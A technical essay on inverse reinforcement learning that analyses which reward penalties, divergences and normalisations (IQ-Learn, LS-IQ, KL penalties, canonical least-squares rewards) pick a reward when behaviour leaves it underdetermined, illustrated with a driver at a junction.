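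The reward difference we infer from a given behaviour depends on the choice of bonus. Suppose a driver at the junction waits 80% of the time. With the usual entropy bonus, the reward for waiting must exceed the reward for going by $\log(0.8/0.2)\approx1.39$. Jeon and colleagues consider, as one alternative, a Tsallis entropy bonus, which here is $\tfrac12(1-\sum_a\pi(a)^2)$. With that bonus, the difference in rewards equals the difference in probabilities, $0.8-0.2=0.6$.

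A penalty on the policy therefore changes the likelihood, not the prior on rewards, because it changes the model of how a driver with given rewards behaves. Jeon and colleagues prove that potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged even with this penalty, so an analyst would still need a prior or an anchor.

### How matching occupancy measures penalises the reward

Let $\rho$ be the learner's occupancy measure and $\rho_E$ the expert's, both scaled to sum to one. The divergence $D_f(\rho\,\|\,\rho_E)$ is the average of $f(\rho/\rho_E)$ over the expert's distribution, so it contains no reward. To introduce one, we can use the convex conjugate of $f$, defined as $f^*(u)=\max_t\,[ut-f(t)]$. A well-behaved convex function is the upper envelope of its tangent lines, so $f(t)=\max_u\,[ut-f^*(u)]$. Substituting this into the divergence, with a separate $u$ for each state-action pair, and writing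 $u=-r(s,a)$, gives

$$D_f(\rho\,\|\,\rho_E)=\max_r\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[\varphi(r)]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[r]\Big\},\qquad \varphi(x)=-f^*(-x).$$

*IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) builds its method on this identity. The maximisation favours a reward that is high where the expert goes and low where the learner goes. Since $\varphi(r) = r - (r-\varphi(r))$, the quantity being maximised is the expert's average reward, minus the learner's average reward, minus a penalty of $r-\varphi(r)$ averaged over the expert's data. Without the penalty, scaling up the reward could widen the gap between the two averages without limit.

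For the chi-squared divergence, take $f(t)=\alpha(t-1)^2$, which gives $\varphi(x)=x-x^2/(4\alpha)$. The problem becomes

$$\max_r\;\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\!\Big[r-\frac{r^2}{4\alpha}\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[r].$$

Each pair can be maximised separately. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\rho_E\,(1-r/2\alpha)=\rho$, so

$$r=2\alpha\Big(1-\frac{\rho}{\rho_E}\Big).$$

Putting this back into the objective gives $\alpha\sum\rho_E\,(1-\rho/\rho_E)^2$, which is $\alpha$ times the chi-squared divergence. A quadratic penalty on the reward and a chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures are thus two forms of the same thing. (Garg and colleagues use $\alpha$ in two ways. In one table the penalty is $\alpha r^2$ and the divergence has weight $1/(4\alpha)$. The convention here is the one in their algorithm.)

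Suppose that, in a one-step choice with $\alpha=1$, the expert waits 80% of the time and the learner 50%. The reward that best separates them is 0.75 for waiting and −3 for going, and the divergence is 0.5625. As the learner's behaviour approaches the expert's, the rewards and the divergence approach zero.

### IQ-Learn as penalised likelihood

IQ-Learn's full objective adds the learner's entropy $H(\pi)$:

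$$\max_r\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[\varphi(r)]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[r]-H(\pi).$$

Whether this is a penalised log-likelihood depends on what remains after the inner minimisation. For a fixed reward, the soft-optimal policy attains the minimum, and the last two terms then equal $-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[V(s_0)]$, where $s_0$ is the starting state.

The next step rewrites that starting value using the expert's data. Along any trajectory, the discounted sum of $V(s_t)-\gamma V(s_{t+1})$ collapses to $V(s_0)$, because each later value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Hence

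$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[V(s_0)]=\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[V(s)-\gamma V(s')\big].$$

Since $r=Q-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$, the difference $\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[r]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[V(s_0)]$ equals $\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[Q-V]$. And $Q(s,a)-V(s)$ is the logarithm of the soft-optimal policy. The objective is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[\log\pi_r(a\mid s)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[r-\varphi(r)\big].$$

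The first term is the expert's average log-likelihood, and the second is the penalty. Garg and colleagues give the chi-squared version. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the version for any $f$ and describes distribution matching as maximum likelihood plus a penalty that depends on the dynamics.

Unlike several older IRL algorithms, IQ-Learn has a properly normalised log-likelihood as its data term, so minimising its loss gives an exact MAP estimate. The occupancy measure discounts later actions, whereas an ordinary likelihood weights every recorded action equally. If a program samples the recorded actions uniformly, the penalised-likelihood interpretation is exact, but the divergence interpretation becomes approximate. Garg and colleagues also point out that the simplification applies only to their offline version, which learns from expert data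 alone.

### The prior behind each divergence

This derivation does not require $f$ to be the chi-squared function. For each visit to a state-action pair, the penalty is $r-\varphi(r)$, so the matching prior density is proportional to $\exp(\varphi(r)-r)$. Garg and colleagues list $\varphi$ for six divergences, and recalculating the conjugates confirms all six. The priors in the last column below are derived here from $\varphi$ and do not appear in their paper.

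| Divergence | $f(t)$ | $\varphi(x)$ | Implied prior on a reward, for one visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | $(t-1)^2$ | $x-x^2/4$ | Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2 |
| Reverse KL | $t\log t$ | $-e^{-(x+1)}$ | Gumbel, peaking at −1, with a long right tail |
| Forward KL | $-\log t$ | $1+\log x$ | Gamma with shape 2, peaking at 1, positive rewards only |
| Squared Hellinger | $(\sqrt t-1)^2$ | $x/(1+x)$ | Generalised inverse Gaussian for $1+x$, so rewards exceed −1 |
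| Jensen–Shannon | $t\log t-(t+1)\log\frac{t+1}{2}$ | $\log(2-e^{-x})$ | $e^{-x}/2$ has a Beta(1, 2) distribution, so rewards exceed −0.69 |
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\lvert t-1\rvert$ | $x$, for $\lvert x\rvert\le\tfrac12$ | Uniform between −½ and ½ |

Every density in the table has a finite integral, so each defines a proper probability distribution. For example, the reverse KL row gives $\exp(-x-e^{-(x+1)})$. With $y=x+1$, this is proportional to $\exp(-y-e^{-y})$, the standard Gumbel density.

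Koev's fourth premise was that other $f$-divergences share the quadratic's Bayesian interpretation "only in the Gaussian limit". If this means that only the quadratic has an exact prior, it is false, as the table shows. If it means that only the quadratic has an exact *Gaussian* prior, it is true, but it gives no reason to prefer the Gaussian to the Gumbel.

The positions of the peaks depend on how $f$ is written. Adding $c(t-1)$ to $f$ leaves the divergence unchanged, because both occupancy measures sum to one, but it moves the implied prior by $-c$. Even the zero centre of IQ-Learn's Gaussian is therefore a convention. Daunas, Esnaola and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Risk Minimization with f-Divergence Regularization*, remove this freedom by requiring the slope of $f$ to be zero at 1. Under their convention, all the smooth priors in the table would peak at zero.

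A divergence does not always determine a single prior either. A ratio of probabilities cannot be negative, so only the values of $f$ for $t\ge0$ affect the divergence. If we compute the chi-squared conjugate from only those values, $\varphi$ is unchanged up to $x=2$ and constant beyond it. The implied prior is then Gaussian up to 2 and has an exponential tail above that. Both priors give the same divergence and the same estimate, because the optimal reward, $2(1-\rho/\rho_E)$, never exceeds 2.

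### What is true about the Gaussian limit

Near its minimum, every smooth penalty in the table is approximately quadratic. The curvature of $r-\varphi(r)$ at its minimum is $1/f''(1)$, so if the minimum is at $\bar r$,

$$r-\varphi(r)\approx\text{constant}+\frac{(r-\bar r)^2}{2f''(1)}.$$

The approximating Gaussian has variance $f''(1)$, which is 2 for chi-squared, 1 for both KL divergences, and ½ for squared Hellinger and Jensen–Shannon. Total variation has no such approximation, because its $f$ has a corner at 1.

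The penalties differ a lot further from the peak. Under reverse KL, the penalty for a reward 2 above the peak is 1.14 higher than at the peak, so the prior density is 32% of its maximum. For a reward 2 below the peak, the penalty is 4.39 higher and the density is about 1% of its maximum. The approximating Gaussian gives 14% on both sides. Using reverse KL therefore assumes that unusually good actions are much more common than unusually bad ones. That seems backwards for driving, where the most extreme outcomes are collisions.

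The number of visits also matters, because the penalty is an average over the data. A pair that the expert visited $n$ times has the prior density raised to the power $n$, and for smooth penalties this power looks increasingly Gaussian as $n$ grows. With 100 visits, the reverse KL prior is down to 15% of its maximum at two standard deviations above the peak and 12% at two below. A Gaussian limit therefore does exist, for the pairs that the expert visited often. But those are the pairs where the data would largely settle the reward anyway. The shape of the prior matters most at rarely visited pairs, where the limit doesn't apply. (Raising a uniform density to a power leaves it uniform, so total variation is the one row that escapes this dependence on the size of the dataset.)

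Koev also objects that other divergences bring asymmetries and extra settings. They can bring asymmetries, as the Gumbel shows, but they don't need extra settings, since multiplying any $f$ in the table by $\alpha$ gives it the same single weight that chi-squared has.

He accepts that other divergences could take a non-zero target, and the dual form shows what such a target does. Apply the same penalty to $r-r_0$ instead of $r$. Substituting $r=r_0+u$ into the maximisation gives

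$$D_f(\rho\,\|\,\rho_E)+\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[r_0]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[r_0].$$

The learner then minimises its divergence from the expert while maximising the target reward $r_0$. This holds for every $f$, so a designer who wants considerate driving could combine a target reward with any divergence in the table.

Garg and colleagues compared several divergences on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft-landing task, using one expert trajectory and 10 random seeds. Jensen–Shannon, Hellinger and chi-squared performed similarly, while KL did worse. The three similar performers imply quite different priors, so the Gaussian shape did not seem to matter much here. But the experiment measured how well the spacecraft landed, which is a weak test of whether the rewards were right.

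### What IQ-Learn's quadratic term assumes

The chi-squared penalty gives a Gaussian prior whose precision at each pair is proportional to the expert's visits to that pair. For one-step choices with $\alpha=1$ and an expert who waits 80% of the time, the penalised fit gives rewards of 0.19 for waiting and −0.77 for going. The reward for going is four times as far from zero because the expert went a quarter as often as it waited. An ordinary quadratic penalty, with equal precision for both actions, would give two rewards of equal size and opposite sign.

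If the expert never goes, IQ-Learn's penalty on the reward for going vanishes. Lowering that reward then always improves the likelihood, so the fit has no finite solution. One observed wait implied a 74% chance of waiting under independent $N(0,2)$ priors on both rewards, but under IQ-Learn's penalty it pushes that chance towards 100%.

Koev's fifth premise is that the quadratic penalty makes the inverse problem well-posed. Garg and colleagues prove that a strongly convex penalty gives a unique solution, but a quadratic averaged over the expert's data is strongly convex only if the expert visits every state-action pair, which rarely happens with a finite set of recordings. Koev's added penalty uses the same average, so it has the same problem. A neural network would still output a number for an unvisited pair, but that number would not come from this prior.

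Random transitions cause another difficulty. The reward $r(s,a)$ contains the *expected* value of the next state, whereas a recorded transition shows only one next state. Garg and colleagues therefore calculate a reward for each transition, $Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$, and note that its average over next states is the correct $r(s,a)$. In the likelihood term this substitution is harmless, because the sampled $V(s')$ cancels. In the penalty it is not, because the average of a square is larger than the square of the average:

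$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')\big)^2\Big]=r(s,a)^2+\gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}\big[V(s')\big].$$

Suppose waiting leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0, and $\gamma=0.9$. The variance is 25, so the extra term is 20.25. Even if the true reward for waiting is zero, its sampled penalty is as large as a reward of 4.5 would incur without the extra term. The fit therefore favours rewards that make the next state's value predictable. A Gaussian prior on $r$ does not favour such rewards, and because $V$ is a nonlinear function of the rewards, the extra term is not quadratic in them.

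The extra term disappears when transitions are deterministic. *Beyond Imitation* (2025), for example, re-derives the IQ-Learn objective for deterministic transitions without discounting. But traffic is not deterministic from one car's point of view, because other drivers make their own choices.

### Averaging over the learner's data as well

*LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) dealt with the missing penalty on unvisited pairs. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues report that IQ-Learn's code for continuous control already differed from its theory. Penalising rewards only on expert data was unstable, so the code averaged the squared reward over the combined expert and learner data.

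Al-Hafez and colleagues worked out what this change does. With equal weights on the two sources and an overall weight $c$ on the penalty, the best separating reward becomes

$$r=\frac1c\cdot\frac{\rho_E-\rho}{\rho_E+\rho},$$

which always lies between $-1/c$ and $1/c$. In the earlier example, with the expert waiting 80% of the time and the learner 50%, the original penalty gave a reward of −3 for going. Keeping the same weight on the expert's data (which means $c=\tfrac12$) and adding the learner's gives −0.86. If the expert never goes, the reward for going is −2 instead of minus infinity.

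The corresponding divergence is a chi-squared divergence between the expert's distribution and an equal mixture of the expert's and the learner's. The main text gives its upper bound as ½, but the formula in the appendix implies a bound of 1, which two distributions reach when they do not overlap.

Completing the square shows that, apart from the entropy term, the objective is a least-squares fit that pulls rewards towards $+1/c$ on the expert's data and towards $-1/c$ on the learner's. The penalty on its own is centred on zero, but combining it with the linear part of the objective shifts the centre to these two targets.

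This repair makes the Bayesian interpretation harder to defend. The precision at each pair now depends partly on how often the learner visits it, and so on the reward being estimated, but a prior cannot depend on the quantity it describes. The penalty also affects which policy is best for a given reward, so the policy is no longer just the soft-optimal one. Al-Hafez and colleagues derived a correction for this, but found it had little effect in practice.

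The LS-IQ experiments used six simulated locomotion tasks, including one with the humanoid robot Atlas, and between 1 and 25 expert demonstrations in the main comparison. LS-IQ matched or outperformed IQ-Learn and three other imitation methods. When the demonstrations included the expert's states but not its actions, LS-IQ performed about as well as before, whereas the basic version of IQ-Learn did not converge on any task.

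Much of the improvement came from a step that does not follow from the divergence. Al-Hafez and colleagues set the target for $Q$ on every expert pair to its maximum possible value, which they justify only by intuition. This helps the learner imitate, but it also pushes all of the expert's actions towards the same value, so $Q$ gives less information about which of them the expert valued most.

### KL penalties as Bayesian inference about behaviour

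KL penalties on policies have an exact Bayesian interpretation of their own. Developers of language models often train a model to earn a high reward while keeping it close to a reference model $\pi_0$. With $x$ for a piece of text and $\beta$ for the weight of the penalty, the objective is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

Korbak and colleagues (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the solution is a posterior distribution. Define

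$$\pi^*(x)=\frac1Z\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting $\pi_0e^{r/\beta}=Z\pi^*$ into $J$ gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when $\pi=\pi^*$. In Bayesian terms, $\pi_0$ is the prior and $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ is the likelihood. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), gives the same account. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and notes that it is mathematically the standard argument behind variational inference, a method for approximating posteriors.

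In this inference, the reward is known and the behaviour is uncertain, which is the reverse of IRL. The soft-optimal driver from the start of this subject has a uniform reference policy, which waits half the time. With a reward difference of 1 and $\beta=1$, the driver has a 73% chance of waiting. In IRL, a KL penalty therefore helps to define the likelihood $P(D\mid r)$, while the quadratic penalty supplies the prior $P(r)$, so a designer can use both.

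KL can also compare two distributions over rewards. Daunas and colleagues study the problem of choosing a distribution $P$ over models that minimises the average loss plus $\lambda D_f(P\,\|\,Q)$, where $Q$ is a reference distribution. With KL, the solution is proportional to $Q$ times $\exp(-\text{loss}/\lambda)$. If the models are candidate rewards, the loss is the average negative log-likelihood of $n$ choices, and $\lambda=1/n$, then the solution is the ordinary posterior with prior $Q$, which may be Gaussian. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the solution has the same support as $Q$ whichever $f$ one uses, so no amount of data can bring back a reward that $Q$ excludes.

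Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, extend the theory of penalised policies beyond KL. They study training from human preferences, in which a person compares two responses and the more rewarding one is more likely to win. For a prompt $x$ and response $a$, the best policy has the form

$$\pi(a\mid x)=\pi_0(a\mid x)\,(f')^{-1}\big(\eta\,(r(x,a)-\lambda(x))\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the inverse of the penalty's weight and $\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. With KL, the inverse function is an exponential and $\lambda(x)$ cancels from the odds between any two responses. Those odds then depend only on the prior odds and the two rewards, as in Bayes' rule. With other divergences, $\lambda(x)$ generally doesn't cancel, so changing the reward of a third response can change the odds between the first two. On policies, then, it is KL that has the straightforward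 Bayesian interpretation.

Wu and colleagues prove that learning remains efficient for a broad class of divergences. One of their algorithms has a total shortfall that grows only logarithmically in the number of rounds $T$, and another learns a policy whose shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/T$. The first result assumes a finite set of candidate rewards that includes the true one, and its constant depends on $f$. The relevant factor is 1 for reverse KL, but for forward KL it is the largest ratio between the probabilities that a policy and the reference give to the same response, which can be large.

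Plain chi-squared does not meet their conditions. Its formula can give a negative probability to a response with a very low reward, so the true solution sets that probability to zero. A mixture of chi-squared and KL avoids this and meets the conditions. These results concern how well a policy performs under a chosen penalty. None of them supports a particular prior on rewards, since the first algorithm estimates the reward by maximum likelihood with no prior.

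### An argument for the quadratic without a prior

Csiszár (1991), in *Why Least Squares and Maximum Entropy?*, supports the quadratic penalty without treating it as a belief. He asks which rules are logically consistent for revising a prior guess at a list of numbers to satisfy exact linear equations. When the numbers can be any real numbers, his postulates lead to least squares, which picks the list with the smallest sum of squared changes from the guess. When the numbers must be positive, they lead to minimizing KL divergence.

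One idea behind the result is transitivity. If someone learns one equation and updates their guess, then learns a second and updates again to satisfy both, the answer should be the same as if they had learned both at once. Least squares has this property, but L1 does not. In an example with three rewards, the initial guess is zero for each, and the equations are $2r_1+r_2=2$ and $r_2+r_3=1$.

| Rule | Both equations together | First equation, then both |
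|---|---|---|
| Least squares | (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) | (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) |
| Smallest absolute changes | (1/2, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |

Transitivity limits the choice to Bregman divergences. For a single number, such a divergence has the form $h(r)-h(r_0)-h'(r_0)(r-r_0)$, with $h$ convex. If we also require that adding the same constant to the reward $r$ and the guess $r_0$ leaves the divergence unchanged, the second derivative of $h$ must be constant, so $h$ is quadratic. This requirement suits rewards because their overall level is often arbitrary.

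Koev's objection to KL needs qualifying for positive quantities. The formula $\sum\,[r\log(r/r_0)-r+r_0]$ works for them even if they don't sum to one, so no softmax is necessary. A designer who describes driving entirely in terms of positive costs could use it to compare two cost functions directly. Koev's rewards can be positive or negative, so his setting falls under the least-squares case.

This argument is a stronger reason to single out the quadratic than its equivalence to a Gaussian prior, but it has limits. Transitivity matters to someone who keeps only one estimate after each update. A Bayesian who keeps the whole posterior gets the same answer in either order of updating under any prior, including a Laplace prior. Csiszár's postulates also include a form of locality, which leads to a sum of separate terms for each number and so excludes smoothness penalties. The equations must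 also be exact, whereas recorded choices are noisy. The closest match in IRL is an observer who knows the expert's soft-optimal policy perfectly. At the junction, this observer knows that $r_{\text{wait}}-r_{\text{go}}$ equals the log odds of waiting, and only has to choose which of the rewards satisfying that equation to report.

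## Which reward the penalty picks when behaviour cannot decide

Even if we know an expert's soft-optimal policy exactly, infinitely many rewards are consistent with it. Adding a penalty narrows the choice, usually to a single reward. Whether we should trust that reward at all depends on what the rejected ones are like.

### The rewards that fit equally well

Potential shaping adds $f(s)-\gamma f(s')$ to the reward for every move from a state $s$ to a state $s'$, where $f$ is any function of the state. Along a trajectory, the discounted additions telescope to $f(s_0)$, so the agent's actions don't affect the total added. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged in every environment.

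For soft-optimal behaviour, potential shaping accounts for all of the ambiguity. As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, the rewards that produce a given policy $\pi$ are exactly

$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+f(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(s')\big],$$

for an arbitrary function $f$. (They multiply $\log\pi$ by the weight on the entropy bonus, which is 1 here.) Half of the proof only rearranges the equations for a soft-optimal policy, which give the reward this form with $f=V$. The other half starts from any $f$, builds a reward from the formula, and shows that its value function is $f$ and its soft-optimal policy is $\pi$. The policy and the value function together therefore determine the reward, but the policy alone contains no information about the value function.

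Kang traces the result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it for discrete-choice models in 2002. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends it to continuous states and actions.

With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ entries, and the policy fixes only $n(k-1)$ of the differences between them. That leaves $n$ free numbers, one for each state. With two actions per state, half of the reward's dimensions are free.

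A longer recording makes the estimate of $\pi$ more precise but does not constrain $f$ any further, because the likelihood depends on the reward only through the policy.

### Where the answer comes from

We can describe any reward by the pair $(\pi,f)$, and the likelihood involves only $\pi$. Bayes' rule then gives

$$p(\pi,f\mid D)\propto P(D\mid\pi)\,p(\pi,f),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p(f\mid\pi,D)=p(f\mid\pi).$$

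Once we know the policy, the posterior over $f$ is the prior over $f$ conditioned on that policy. Learning the policy can therefore change our beliefs about $f$ only if we built a connection between the two into the prior.

With a Gaussian prior, $p(f\mid\pi)$ is also Gaussian, because the reward is a linear function of $f$ once $\pi$ is fixed. Its peak gives the compatible reward with the smallest quadratic penalty. The peak is also the mean, so the MAP estimate and the posterior mean no longer differ when the observer knows the policy exactly.

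The junction shows what the penalty does. There is one state and one choice, $\gamma=0$, and the expert waits 80% of the time. The policy fixes the difference in rewards at $\log(0.8/0.2)=1.386$, and each penalty then chooses a level:

- The equal-weight quadratic gives 0.693 for waiting and −0.693 for going.
- A quadratic weighted by the expert's visits, as in IQ-Learn, gives 0.277 and −1.109.
- L1 does not choose. Waiting can be worth anything from 0 to 1.386, with going worth 1.386 less, and the total penalty is the same throughout.

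The L1 ties come from using the MAP estimate. Under independent Laplace priors, the posterior over the level is flat across that range and symmetric around its middle, so the posterior mean gives rewards of 0.693 and −0.693, the same as the equal-weight quadratic penalty.

A non-zero target works the same way. If the designer's target is 3 for waiting and 2 for going, the equal-weight quadratic gives 3.193 and 1.807. These rewards average 2.5, as the target does. Any positive penalty weight, however small, would give the same average, because the data do not constrain it. The penalty therefore imposes the target's average completely here, although Koev describes his target as a soft preference.

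Evidence from other drivers would not help much either. If we also infer their rewards from choices, no number of drivers would reveal the levels. Evidence about the level has to come from another source, such as measured outcomes.

### A new option

Suppose the city opens a bypass worth 0 to every driver. The equal-weight quadratic penalty gives waiting a reward of 0.693, so a planner who trusts this reward concludes that waiting is still the best action. But the driver's true rewards might be −1 for waiting and −2.386 for going. These also differ by 1.386, so they fit the old behaviour equally well, but they make the bypass the best action.

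Under any penalty centred on zero, the estimated reward for the expert's favourite action is never negative. If both rewards were negative, raising them by the same amount would reduce the penalty without changing the predicted behaviour. Because of this bias, the estimate can never show that a driver disliked both of the old options.

The full posterior is more informative than the penalised fit. It gives a 16% chance that the bypass beats waiting under independent $N(0,1)$ priors, and a 46% chance if the priors have a standard deviation of 10 instead. The penalised fit is 0.693 in both cases. A Bayesian who believes either prior would still choose waiting, because its expected reward is positive, but both probabilities come from the prior, and no recording from the old junction could correct them.

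### Changed roads

With longer journeys, the ambiguity also affects predictions about what happens when actions lead to new places. Suppose a driver with discount factor $\gamma=0.9$ turns left at a fork 80% of the time. The left road leads to a lake and the right road to a factory, and the trip ends on arrival with a reward for the place. The driver might prefer the left road by 1.386 and have no preference between the destinations, or might not care about the roads and value the lake 1.54 more than the factory. Shaping turns one of these rewards into the other.

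Now a diversion swaps the destinations. A driver who likes the left road still turns left 80% of the time, while one who likes the lake turns left only 20% of the time. An equal-weight quadratic penalty on all four rewards assigns 0.38 and −0.38 to the roads and 0.34 and −0.34 to the places. With these rewards, the predicted chance of a left turn after the diversion is 54%. That would be right for a driver with this mix of tastes, but we have no evidence that this driver has it.

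Cao and colleagues say the fundamental challenge of IRL is separating immediate rewards from future ones. They show that we can recover the reward up to a constant if we observe the same agent under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments. At the fork, watching the driver before and after the diversion gives one equation for the sum of the two effects and one for their difference, which together separate the taste for the road from the taste for the lake. The leftover constant would still matter for a new option such as the bypass.

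### The canonical least-squares reward

One response to the ambiguity is to define the problem so that it has a single answer. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, do this with what they call the canonical least-squares reward:

$$R_{\mathrm{LS}}=\arg\min_{R\ \text{compatible with}\ \pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho^*}\big[R(s,a)^2\big],$$

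where $\rho^*$ is the expert's long-run distribution over state-action pairs. This is the reward that a zero-centred quadratic penalty, weighted by the expert's visits, would choose for an observer who knew the policy exactly. At the junction it is 0.277 for waiting and −1.109 for going. The minimum is unique because, for $\gamma<1$, every non-zero $f$ changes the reward by an amount that shows up in the average square.

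They estimate it in two steps. Penalised maximum likelihood gives the policy, and a least-squares projection of its logarithm gives the reward. The projection cannot enlarge an error in the log-policy, so the accuracy of the reward depends on how well the first step works. If a fixed number of parameters describes the policy, the squared error falls roughly in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of recorded steps. If the policy is only known to come from a soft $Q$ with smoothness $\beta$ in $d$ state variables, the squared error falls roughly as

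$$N^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}.$$

With $\beta=2$ and two state variables, ten times as much data reduces the squared error by a factor of 4.6. With ten state variables, the factor is only 1.9. A proven lower bound has the same power of $N$, so no estimator could do much better. But that bound is for a shaping function fixed in advance, so it measures how hard the policy is to learn.

These guarantees assume an exact projection. In practice, the transition probabilities are unknown too, and the bound on the error from approximating them contains a factor of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 9 when $\gamma=0.9$ and 99 when $\gamma=0.99$.

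The estimate converges to $R_{\mathrm{LS}}$, which need not be the expert's reward. If the true rewards at the junction are −1 and −2.386, the estimate ends up 1.277 too high for both actions, however long the recording is. Adding a constant to every reward does not change the expert's behaviour, so the compatible reward with the smallest average square always averages zero over that behaviour. The estimate therefore has the same average for an expert who hates every available option as for one who enjoys them all. Belomestny and colleagues describe their least-squares step as selecting a representative of the compatible rewards.

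The representative also makes comparisons between people misleading. Suppose two drivers both value waiting at 0, but the second dislikes going more, so the first waits 80% of the time and the second 95%. Their canonical rewards for waiting are 0.28 and 0.15, respectively.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure accuracy without choosing among rewards that produce the same behaviour. Their rewards are weighted sums of known features, and they weight errors in the parameters by the curvature of the loss, so an error that the data could never reveal counts as zero. On this measure, an estimate of 0.277 and −1.109 is perfect when the truth is −1 and −2.386. Their squared error falls as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of recorded trajectories, but this does not guarantee anything about the bypass.

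### Saying the convention out loud

Two recent papers generalise the economists' approach of assuming a value for one anchor action in each state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) and van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, both require that, in every state,

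$$\sum_a\nu(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)=g(s),$$

where the analyst chooses the weights $\nu$ and the average $g$. Putting all the weight on one action makes it the anchor. Equal weights with $g=0$ make the rewards in each state sum to zero.

Exactly one compatible reward satisfies the constraint, and the analyst can find it with standard tools. The analyst estimates the policy $\pi$, treats $\log\pi-g$ as a reward, and computes the ordinary long-run value $q(s,a)$ of following $\nu$ under that reward. The compatible reward is then $g(s)+q(s,a)$ minus the $\nu$-weighted average of $q$ in that state. Changing the normalisation doesn't require re-estimating the policy.

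At the junction, each of these conventions makes a different prediction about the bypass:

| Convention | Waiting | Going | Chance that a soft-optimal driver takes the bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going is worth 0 | 1.386 | 0 | 17% |
| Rewards sum to zero (same as the equal-weight quadratic) | 0.693 | −0.693 | 29% |
| Average reward under the expert's policy is zero (same as the visit-weighted quadratic) | 0.277 | −1.109 | 38% |
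| Waiting is worth 0 | 0 | −1.386 | 44% |
| Reward is the log-policy | −0.223 | −1.609 | 50% |

The true chance would be 69% if waiting were really worth −1.

So in a single state, a quadratic penalty is a normalisation under another name. With longer journeys, it imposes a stranger one. Setting the derivative of the equal-weight penalty with respect to $f(x)$ to zero gives

$$\sum_a r(x,a)=\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(x\mid s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

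The total reward in each state must equal $\gamma$ times the sum of the rewards of the actions that lead there, each weighted by its probability of doing so. At the fork, the lake's 0.34 is 0.9 times the 0.38 for turning left. Probably nobody would defend this condition as a fact about drivers, but anyone who uses the penalty to predict the effect of the diversion relies on it. A smooth covariance would impose a different condition. An explicit normalisation is at least easy to question, because a colleague can ask whether going is really worth 0.

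Data can sometimes settle that question. A hospital, for example, might have separate records of patients' conditions and outcomes. If the outcomes measure what the decision-makers care about, so that the average outcome in each state measures the average reward, the analyst can use that average for $g$, with the observed policy as $\nu$, and the level then comes from evidence. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* tests this in a simulation with 20 actions, where adding the outcome sample gave better rewards than anchor-action methods using behaviour alone.

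Another option is to restrict the form of the reward. Adversarial IRL trains a classifier to tell the expert's moves from the learner's, and tries to separate the classifier's score into reward and shaping. Kang shows that this works only if the reward depends on the state alone, transitions are deterministic, the states are suitably connected, and training reaches an exact equilibrium. Unlike a normalisation, which can represent any preferences over actions, this restriction can be false. At the fork, a state-only reward would attribute the left turns entirely to the lake, which would be wrong for a driver who likes the scenery on the left road.

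### When any compatible reward will do

One defence of the quadratic penalty is that its choice of reward often doesn't matter. van der Laan and colleagues prove that if the transitions and the discount factor stay the same, every compatible reward gives the same difference in value between any two policies. Shaping adds the average of $f$ over the starting states to every policy's value, so the addition cancels when two policies are compared. Even the log-policy, which requires only an estimate of the behaviour, ranks policies correctly, and van der Laan and colleagues use it to construct confidence intervals for differences in value without any prior on rewards.

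The same holds if somebody removes an option. The remaining actions keep their relative long-run values under any compatible reward, so the prediction of how the driver will adapt does not depend on $f$. Adding an option is different, because the old behaviour contains no comparison with it. The result also generally fails when the transitions or the discount factor change, as it did at the fork.

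*Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar argument in robotics. Their method learns a score for each action from demonstrations of manipulation tasks. The score ranks actions correctly within a state, but comparisons between states contain an unknown offset. They point out that the offset cancels when a robot chooses among actions in one state, but that adding an arbitrary offset to a reward can change the best policy over a sequence of states. This limits the reply a little. Any *compatible* reward will do, but a function that only ranks the actions correctly in each state may not be compatible, because a large bonus in one state can make a robot keep returning to it.

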